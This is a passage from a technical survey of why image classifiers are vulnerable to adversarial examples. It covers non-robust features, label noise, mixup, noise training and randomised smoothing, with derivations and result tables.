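$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - \mathbb{E}\,g| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2c)},$$

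where $c$ is a constant of the distribution. For Gaussian inputs scaled to have a length of about 1, $c = 1$.

Take any classifier that errs on a share $\mu$ of inputs, and let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Moving an input by some distance changes $g$ by at most that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. On the errors themselves $g$ is zero, which differs from its average $m$ by exactly $m$. So $\mu$ can be no larger than the right-hand side with $t = m$, and rearranging gives

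$$m \le \sqrt{\frac{2c \ln(2/\mu)}{d}}.$$

With 1% error in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most 0.059, or about 6% of the length of an input. No training method or amount of data changes this bound. To raise the average distance to half the length of an input, the error rate would have to fall below $10^{-166}$.

The bound depends on its assumption about the inputs, and images do not fill pixel space the way a Gaussian does. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. With $d = 10$ and 1% error, the bound is 1.03, which is longer than the inputs themselves and therefore uninformative. Min and Vidal also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small part of the input space. Photographs plausibly do, and people still recognise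 them easily after the changes that fool networks, so these theorems do not show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for images.

### Input dimension

Both problems get worse in high dimensions because, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with their linear unit, many small changes add up when an attacker matches their signs to those of the weights. Let the score be $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1 and all $d$ weights have the same size, $1/\sqrt{d}$. An aligned change of $\epsilon$ to every input moves the score by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about $\epsilon$. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one, although both changes have the same size in the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms. A network can therefore look stable under random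 noise and still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

High dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. Replacing each pixel with four identical copies and rescaling the weights to length 1 doubles the attacker's effect on the score, but it also doubles the score of every clean image, so the attacker gains nothing. Dimension hurts when clean scores grow more slowly than the attacker's effect. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, 99.9% accuracy with $d$ weak features requires each feature to have a mean of only $3/\sqrt{d}$, and shifting each feature by $6/\sqrt{d}$ then reverses the answer. That shift is 0.06 for 10,000 features and 0.006 for a million.

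Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). For a small radius $\epsilon$, an $L_\infty$ attacker can increase the loss by at most about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient. Standard initialisation scales the random weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers. This makes each entry of the gradient about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the sum is about $\sqrt{d}$. The paper proves that this scaling holds for many architectures, regardless of how the layers connect.

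The proof applies to networks before training, and Vardi and colleagues warn that results about random networks may not hold for trained ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments that the dependence on dimension persisted after both standard and adversarial training, although stronger regularisation weakened it.

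## Experiments on what makes standard networks vulnerable

In the weak-feature example of Tsipras and colleagues, training produces a fragile classifier even with unlimited data, whereas in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, more data solves the problem. The proofs don't establish which case real photographs resemble. Experimenters have investigated this by changing one thing about training, such as the labels or the content of the images, and measuring the effect on the network.

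### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

The best-known experiment comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make. If the attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation, the feature is useful but non-robust. Tsipras and colleagues had built such features into an artificial problem. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary photographs contain them, and tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

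1. Train a standard network, a ResNet-50, on the ordinary training images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random, whatever the picture shows.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to push the network's answer towards the target class, within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.009 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture of a dog that the network now takes for a cat enters the new training set as a cat.
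5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images alone, using ordinary ERM.
6. Test the new network on the ordinary test images, with their correct labels.

About nine in ten of the new training labels look wrong to a person. The new network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish. They also ran a version in which the target was always the next class on the list.

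| Training images | Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | That random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | That next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The attack in step 3 inserted a faint pattern that really does help to predict the class. Suppose the new network learned that a certain faint speckle means "cat". This rule works on ordinary photographs of cats, to which nobody has added the speckle, so those photographs must already contain something like it. If the perturbations had been noise, an accident of the first network's weights or training sample, the new network could still have learned the rule, but it would have been useless on the test images.

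This favours the objective diagnosis, because a pattern that predicts the labels of unseen images lowers the expected risk too, and more photographs from the same source would only make it easier to find. Ilyas and colleagues contrast this with the model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which adversarial inputs could not serve as training examples of the opposite class unless the attacker is so strong that no robust classifier exists. They still regard the two accounts as compatible. A network that can't use the non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it should need more images.

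The perturbations may also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage for the random targets and found that it could account for a small amount of test accuracy. The version with the next class as the target rules out this explanation, because the visible content of a training image never matches its label, and a network that relied on that content would answer "next class" for every test image. The new network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next class for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The useful faint patterns had largely disappeared, and the new network learned the shifted labels from the visible content.

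The new network might also be copying the first one, since the perturbations came from a classifier with 95% accuracy and carry information about how it works. But whatever the new network copied still works on unaltered photographs, and other architectures could learn it too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with next-class labels, and those that learned more from them were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50. One would expect this if adversarial examples transfer because networks rely on the same patterns, although five architectures are a small sample.

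The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and that a new network can't learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and argues that the theory of non-robust features doesn't cover them.

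### Training on images without the fragile patterns

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make standard training produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by building a replacement for each CIFAR-10 training image. They started from another image, chosen at random, and altered it until it produced activations similar to the original's in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The replacement kept the original's label. The features that the adversarially trained network used were therefore still informative, while everything else came from the random starting image and had no systematic relation to the label.

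They then trained a new network on the replacements with ordinary ERM and attacked it with PGD on the usual test images. As a control, they made a second set of replacements the same way, but from a standard network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, replacements from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
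| Standard, replacements from an adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The first three rows use the same number of training images and the same type of loss, so a shortage of examples can't explain the jump from 4.5% to 48.2%, which came from the content of the images. However, producing the better images required a network trained against attacks. The experiment therefore moves knowledge of the attacker from the training procedure into the data, but loses much of it, as the last row shows.

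Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenged both halves of this account. Their first objection is that a pattern can predict labels while carrying little information about what the picture shows. For example, a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in the training images of one class, predicts that class. They proposed that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning, so they compared supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise.

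Li and colleagues trained each method on replacement images of this kind, then fitted a linear classifier to the learned representation. To make the methods comparable, they divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79% of its natural-image accuracy with the robust replacements and 43% with the non-robust ones. The worst of the four methods kept 31% with the non-robust replacements. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

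This seems a fair criticism of the word "features" but a weaker one of the explanation, because a standard classifier learns from labels, and a faint pattern needs only to predict them to be useful. A method that never sees labels has no particular reason to pick out the same pattern. Li and colleagues also used the replacement images, not the relabelled adversarial examples, so the 63.3% and 43.7% stand. Another of their results strengthens the case against the training objective. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. A network's weak points seem to depend more on what it is trained to do than on its architecture.

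Their second objection is that networks trained on robust replacements remain vulnerable. Under $L_\infty$ attacks at a radius of 4/255, one supervised network had a robust accuracy of 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. With self-supervised training, robust accuracy fell as low as 0.23%. Li and colleagues infer that cleaning the data is not enough and that the model also contributes to the vulnerability. But part of the drop from the figures of Ilyas and colleagues must come from the larger perturbations. A change of 4/255 to each of the 3,072 values has an $L_2$ length of 0.87, well beyond the radii of 0.25 and 0.5 in the original test. Ilyas and colleagues did find modest robustness at those radii, but it did not extend far beyond them.

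### Fitting wrong labels

Mislabelled training examples are a cleaner candidate for the finite-data diagnosis. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog, a network that fits every training label must classify that picture as a dog. It will usually do the same in some region around the picture, and an attacker can push nearby pictures of cats into that region. The network may still do well on ordinary test images if few of them fall there.

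In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested this first on a simple problem. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one or the other. They flipped some of the labels, trained a small network, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an $L_\infty$ radius of 64/255.

The flipped labels did little harm until the network fitted them. With little noise, all the examples of a class were almost identical, so the network could not single out the mislabelled ones. Its training error stayed high, but it made few errors on test images, with or without an attack. With a noise variance of 1, the network could recognise each example by its noise, and its training error fell to zero. For a range of flip rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose considerably.

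Sanyal and colleagues also found that, in the network's own representation of the images, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. The network took longer to fit these mislabelled examples than the correctly labelled ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before it had fitted them. This is one reason stopping training early can help. On the full MNIST dataset, with random labels for a share of the training images, the error under attack again rose much faster than the ordinary test error.

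Sanyal and colleagues found wrongly labelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and observed that standard training fitted them while adversarial training did not. In a larger test, they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network reached 100% training accuracy, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. Adversarial training therefore reduced the memorisation of wrong labels, but 9,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, so the network must still have fitted most of them.

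Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, studied how much adversarial vulnerability comes from fitting wrong labels alone. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, and $N$ balls cover the whole region where inputs occur, each with a radius half the maximum distance an attacker can move an input. They prove that once the number of training examples exceeds $N/\eta$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, every classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. With that many examples, a large share of inputs have mislabelled examples within the attacker's reach.

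For images, $N$ is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need at least $10^{784}$ examples at a radius of 0.2 on MNIST, whereas the experiments showed the effect with 50,000. They also prove that the theorem can't be improved much without further assumptions. In one of their examples, a classifier fits a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension and remains robust almost everywhere, because the mislabelled points are too far apart to affect most inputs. Real networks evidently let each wrong label affect a much larger region than they have to. So, as in the proofs about implicit bias, part of the cause is which network training selects among those that fit the data.

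Label noise doesn't fit neatly under either diagnosis. The classifier with the lowest expected risk would normally predict the majority label in each neighbourhood despite scattered mistakes, so the fault does lie in the empirical risk, which falls each time the network fits a mistake. But more data of the same quality would also contain more mistakes, and Paleka and Sanyal's theorem suggests that a network that kept fitting them all would eventually become more vulnerable. The remedy would be to stop the network from fitting them, which mixup is supposed to do.

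Removing the wrong labels would probably be a partial remedy. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, mistakes by human labellers harmed robustness less than uniformly random mistakes at the same rate. Sanyal and colleagues say that removing the wrong labels would not be enough, and offer evidence for another cause. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes grouped into broader ones. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad classes directly and another on the narrow classes, adding up the second network's outputs to get an answer for each broad class. The second network had a lower error under attack at every radius they tried, although both had trained on the same images. This agrees with the theorem in *Feature Averaging* that training yields a more robust network when labels name the cluster as well as the class. The result supports, in a broad sense, the diagnosis that the training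 objective is at fault, since the second network had a different task to learn, but the narrow labels also gave it more information about each image.

### Reducing memorisation

The experiments with wrong labels suggest how mixup might improve robustness. If fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable, and mixup discourages this fitting, then a network trained with mixup should be harder to attack. In their experiment with corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, Zhang and colleagues showed that mixup does discourage it. They replaced 50% of the labels in one version and 80% in another, and compared mixup with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

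| Method | Best test error during training | Final test error | Final training error on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.5% | 73.9% | 0.83% |
| ERM with dropout | 30.9% | 35.1% | 86.37% |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 32$ | 25.3% | 30.9% | 85.44% |
| Mixup with dropout, $\alpha = 8$ | 24.0% | 24.8% | 87.67% |

A network that had learned nothing about the random labels would fail to match about 90% of them, since a guess is right one time in ten, so mixup prevented most of the memorisation. But mixup also fit the labels that Zhang and colleagues had left alone less well, with a training error of 18.92% compared with 0.62% for ERM.

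Zhang and colleagues did not attack any of the networks in this test, so it does not show that less memorisation makes a network more robust. The test also used much stronger mixing than the $\alpha = 1$ of their ordinary CIFAR-10 experiments. Dropout prevented the memorisation of random labels about as well as mixup did, so if preventing memorisation were the main way mixup made networks robust, dropout should make them about equally robust.

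*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation without corrupting the class labels. Each training image gets a random label in addition to its real one. The network trains on the real labels as usual, while a small extra layer is trained to predict the random labels from the network's internal representation of the image. An image's class doesn't help predict its random label, so the extra layer can succeed only if the representation identifies individual training images. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the layer predicted about 70% of them correctly by the end of training.

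Becker and colleagues applied this measure to mixup with a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. They mixed the random labels together with the images and class labels during training, and measured accuracy on the random labels using unmixed training images. Larger values of $\alpha$ lowered this accuracy. But even at $\alpha = 10$, where most mixtures are close to half and half, the network memorised a substantial amount. Mixup makes memorisation harder, but a network can learn to recognise an image from its mixtures.

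Becker and colleagues also used the measure as a regulariser, a training penalty that pushes the network towards representations from which the extra layer cannot predict the random labels. They attacked the ImageNet transformer with and without this penalty at an $L_\infty$ radius of 1/255. One attack was APGD-T, a version of PGD from the AutoAttack set that targets particular wrong classes.

| Attack | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
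|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| APGD-T | 17.6% | 18.5% |

This is evidence that reducing memorisation can go together with slightly better robustness, but it is not evidence about mixup, because Becker and colleagues did not attack their mixup networks. In the networks they attacked, the penalty had reduced memorisation. The improvement also may not be specific to robustness, since accuracy on unaltered images rose by 1.5 percentage points at the same setting, from about 67% to 68.5%. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly after PGD rose only from about 25% to 26%.

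The gain is small compared with the change in memorisation. A new layer that Becker and colleagues trained on a network that had learned under the penalty predicted only 14.65% of the random labels, compared with about 70% for an ordinary network. If memorising individual images were the main reason this transformer is vulnerable, one would expect such a large reduction to protect more than one or two images in a hundred from an attack at so small a radius. However, the penalty may have left some of the memorisation in place. Becker and colleagues applied it to the last layer, and several earlier layers then became better at identifying individual images.

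## Proofs about training with random noise

The Gaussian vicinity adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value and keeps the label. It is simple enough to analyse by hand because short formulas describe how the noise and an attacker each change the loss. From these, one can calculate how much protection training with noise should give.

### What noise adds to the loss

Fix a network and one training example, and write $\ell(x)$ for the loss as a function of the input. For small noise $z$, the second-order Taylor expansion is

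$$\ell(x + z) \approx \ell(x) + z \cdot \nabla \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z^\top H z,$$

where the gradient $\nabla \ell$ collects the slopes of the loss and the Hessian $H$ collects its second derivatives. Now average over the noise. Every entry of $z$ has mean zero, so the gradient term vanishes. The entries are independent, so the products of different entries also average to zero. Only the squares remain, and each averages $\sigma^2$:

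$$\mathbb{E}\, \ell(x + z) \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \text{tr}\, H.$$

The trace, $\text{tr}\, H$, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries and measures the total curvature of the loss. To this order, noise training penalises curvature but not slope, because where the loss is linear, however steep, noise lowers it as often as it raises it, and by the same amount.

Christopher Bishop worked out in 1995 what this means for squared error, $\ell = (f(x) - y)^2$. The added term is then

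$$\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2^2 + \sigma^2 \big(f(x) - y\big)\, \text{tr}\, \nabla^2 f(x).$$

Near the best possible fit, the output equals the average label for each input, so the second part averages to zero. This leaves a penalty on the squared slope of the network's output, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation. For a linear model, the slope is $w$ and the penalty is $\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2$, as in ridge regression.

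An attacker with a small $L_2$ radius $\epsilon$ moves straight up the gradient, which gives

$$\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert_2.$$

The leading term in the attacker's gain is the slope of the loss, which cancelled out of the noise average. The gain also shrinks more slowly than the noise penalty, since halving the radius halves the gain, while halving $\sigma$ divides the penalty by four. The cancellation depends on the noise being symmetric around the example, and mixup's shifts towards other examples are not symmetric.

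For a linear model with squared error, both results are exact. Let $e = w \cdot x + b - y$ be the error on the original example. Noise raises the loss from $e^2$ to $e^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2$, and the attacker raises it to

$$\big(|e| + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2\big)^2 = e^2 + 2\epsilon |e| \lVert w \rVert_2 + \epsilon^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2.$$

Noise in $d$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If this equals the length of the attack, then $\sigma = \epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ and the noise penalty is $\epsilon^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2 / d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the penalty is 3,072 times smaller than the last term in the attacker's formula. Making the two equal requires $\sigma = \epsilon$, which means noise about 55 times as long as the attack.

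### Random and worst-case directions

The same gap appears in the distance to the decision boundary. If an input with 3,072 values lies 0.3 from a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.5, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. Only the perpendicular part can change the class, and it is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.1. It exceeds 0.3 with probability $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. An attacker puts the whole change into the perpendicular direction and needs a length of only 0.3.

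Training on such noise rarely produces the error that the attacker exploits. With fresh noise on each of 200 passes through the data, a training image at this distance would cross the boundary 0.27 times on average, and about three quarters of such images would never cross it. Noisy copies that only come close to the boundary also add slightly to the cross-entropy loss, so the noise still provides a weak training signal.

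Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version about how far an input must move in a random direction before its class changes. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ perpendicular to a flat boundary, so reaching the boundary takes about $\sqrt{d}$ times the margin. An attacker who can choose the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin. With 1% of the dimensions, the change has to be only about ten times as long as the best unrestricted one, which may still be too small to notice.

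The theorem extends to curved boundaries that bend gently enough. At every point on the boundary between two classes, a ball with a radius of at least $5d/m$ times the margin must fit on either side without crossing the boundary. For a single random direction and a CIFAR-10 image, the radius must be more than 15,000 times the margin. Nobody can verify this directly for a large network, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction. They compared the shortest successful change in a random subspace with the predicted length on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with anywhere from a hundredth of the dimensions to all of them.

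Those averages are still far from the case of a single random direction, which is closest to Gaussian noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives bounds for the noise itself. For linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the tolerable noise again grows as $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary, and the bounds also accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues call this a blessing of dimensionality, since an input very close to the boundary can still withstand a good deal of noise. Accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence that the margins are large.

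### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this calculation around. If a classifier with a flat boundary errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at distance

$$-\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23, compared with a typical noise length of 5.5. A network that misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred should therefore have an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original image than those copies are. Ford and colleagues argue that the errors found with random noise and those found by an attacker lie in the same region, and that the attacker finds the point in it nearest to the image. On this account, adversarial examples need not lie in rare pockets scattered through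 the space, as Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

To test this, they took networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found, for each test image, the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified input. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts for a flat boundary, both for standard networks and for networks trained on noise. An adversarially trained network deviated most from this line, with errors farther away than predicted.

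The formula is less reliable for a single image. At $\sigma = 0.08$, one ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle, from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. A targeted attack found a poodle error at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri. If the boundary with the indri class were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Either the network often classifies noisy copies of the panda as an indri, or the boundary there is far from flat.

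Ford and colleagues also prove a theorem about the noisy images themselves, which holds whatever the shape of the boundary. Noisy copies of an image follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them, whereas the concentration theorems for clean images rest on doubtful assumptions about how photographs are distributed. If any classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the copies, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Five networks already came close to this maximum distance, so their errors can be moved much farther from the noisy images only by reducing the error rate on those images.

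The theorem does not cover the clean image at the centre of the noise, so a network can resist small changes to that image without becoming more accurate in noise. Madry's adversarially trained MNIST network did this under Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a strongly non-linear boundary. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken by getting around their masked gradients, and none had improved accuracy in noise. Testing a new defence in noise is therefore a quick check for gradient masking, although Madry's network shows that a real defence can fail it.

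If errors under noise and errors under attack share a cause, training on noise should also help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, but less than adversarial training did. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) measured both kinds of error on CIFAR-10. They drew noise uniformly from an $L_\infty$ ball with a radius of about 8/255, and attacked within the same ball using seven steps of PGD.

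| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise, 8/255 | Robust accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| Noise within 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| Noise about three times as large | 87.9% | 88.1% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial training | 88.1% | 88.1% | 40.1% |

The network trained on noise within 8/255 correctly classifies 92.4% of random points in the attacker's region, yet PGD finds an error there for 99.8% of the images. As with the linear score discussed earlier, this is because an attacker aligns all 3,072 changes with the weights, while random changes mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size, the attack moves the score 96 times as far as uniform noise within the same limits typically does. Even a network whose score can tolerate a shift of ten standard deviations of noise would fail against an attack using about a tenth of the permitted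 change.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report a much larger benefit from Gaussian noise on a controlled visual problem, where they could approximate training on infinite data. With such training, ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary between the classes, but adversarial examples still existed almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to the manifold, the thin region of input space that real examples occupy, reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect without restricting the attacker.

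Their result fits the proofs of Frei and colleagues, in which more samples from $P$ never constrain the network between clusters. Noise puts training examples into the empty space around the data. But photographs are scarcer than synthetic images, and a network can overfit noisy copies of the photographs it trains on. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

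Training with noise can also make a network less accurate on some kinds of image corruption. On ImageNet, it raised average accuracy over a set of common corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under changes of contrast.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise does give a guarantee against every attack within a certain radius if the classifier also uses it when making predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier, and build a second classifier $g$ from it. To classify an input, $g$ takes a majority vote over noisy copies:

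$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ that maximises } \Pr\big[f(x + z) = c\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning class receives at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. Then $g$ returns the same class for every input within $L_2$ distance

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, this gives $R = 0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. If we also know that no other class gets more than a share $q$ of the votes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$, which is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several classes.

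The proof asks how many votes an attacker could possibly remove. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues show this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. In this worst case, the share of votes after the move is

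$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With the numbers above, a move of 0.25 leaves at least 91% of the votes, a move of 0.5 leaves at least 63%, and a move of 0.58 could reduce the share to half.

Ford and colleagues use the same formula for $R$, with the error rate $\mu$ equal to $1 - p$. For the network itself, the formula estimates the distance to the nearest error, assuming the boundary is flat. For the voting classifier, it gives a lower limit on the margin whatever the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

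The guarantee covers only $g$, not the network $f$. Even if $f$ classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a picture as a cat, it may have adversarial examples extremely close to the picture. It may even misclassify the unaltered picture, since a single point has no effect on the vote. Training $f$ on noise and then using it directly gives no certificate. The certificate guarantees that $g$'s answer stays the same within the certified radius, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

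The theorem holds however the engineer trains $f$, but the vote would usually be poor without training on noise, because noisy images look quite unlike natural ones and a standard network has not been trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore train on the same Gaussian noise that they use in the vote. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *RegMixup* that this is vicinal risk minimisation with a Gaussian vicinity, a description they had not found in the work on smoothing.

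A short calculation connects the vicinal loss to the guarantee. Let $L$ be the average cross-entropy over the noisy copies of one input. Whenever $f$ is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, and the loss is at least $\ln 2$. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most $L / \ln 2$, and the certified radius is at least

$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{L}{\ln 2}\right)$$

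as long as $L$ is below $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, an average loss of 0.007 is enough for a radius of 0.58. So a low average loss over a neighbourhood does imply worst-case robustness, for the vote though not for the network.

In practice, nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly. Cohen and colleagues' program draws 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to estimate a lower limit on its share. It abstains if that limit is not above one half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while making a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

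Sampling also limits the radius the program can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, that radius is only about $3.8\sigma$. Larger radii need stronger noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify, as the ImageNet results show.

| $\sigma$ | Largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
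| 0.50 | 1.9 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These radii are small by the standards of $L_\infty$ attacks. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 3.0, and the certified accuracy at that radius is 12%. But Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures tolerate more noise per pixel before their content disappears, so the certified radius can grow with resolution.

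Later work has mostly tried to improve the base classifier. SmoothMix, which Jongheon Jeong and colleagues published in 2021, searches for an adversarial example against the voting classifier, then trains on mixtures of the original image and that example. The labels become less certain as the mixture gets closer to the adversarial example. This is meant to lower the classifier's confidence where it is sure of the wrong class, so that the boundary moves away from the original image. Ordinary mixup mixes each image with a random second image instead of an adversarial example.

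Training a new network for each noise level takes a lot of computation. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) instead fine-tunes an existing network, and describes denoised smoothing as another practical way to avoid training from scratch. It still calls randomised smoothing the state of the art for certifying $L_2$ robustness. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies classifiers that combine the votes of many networks, and derives a bound on their error over the whole input distribution that holds within a certified radius. The bound suggests penalising the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the most that a layer can stretch its input. In experiments, this penalty improved certified robustness and added little computing time.

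### Probabilistic robustness

Some engineers care about random disturbances more than about attackers. A medical scanner adds noise to its images, for instance, but does not search for the noise that would cause a wrong diagnosis. For such cases Wang and colleagues define the statistically robust risk, the expected loss when real inputs arrive with random perturbations:

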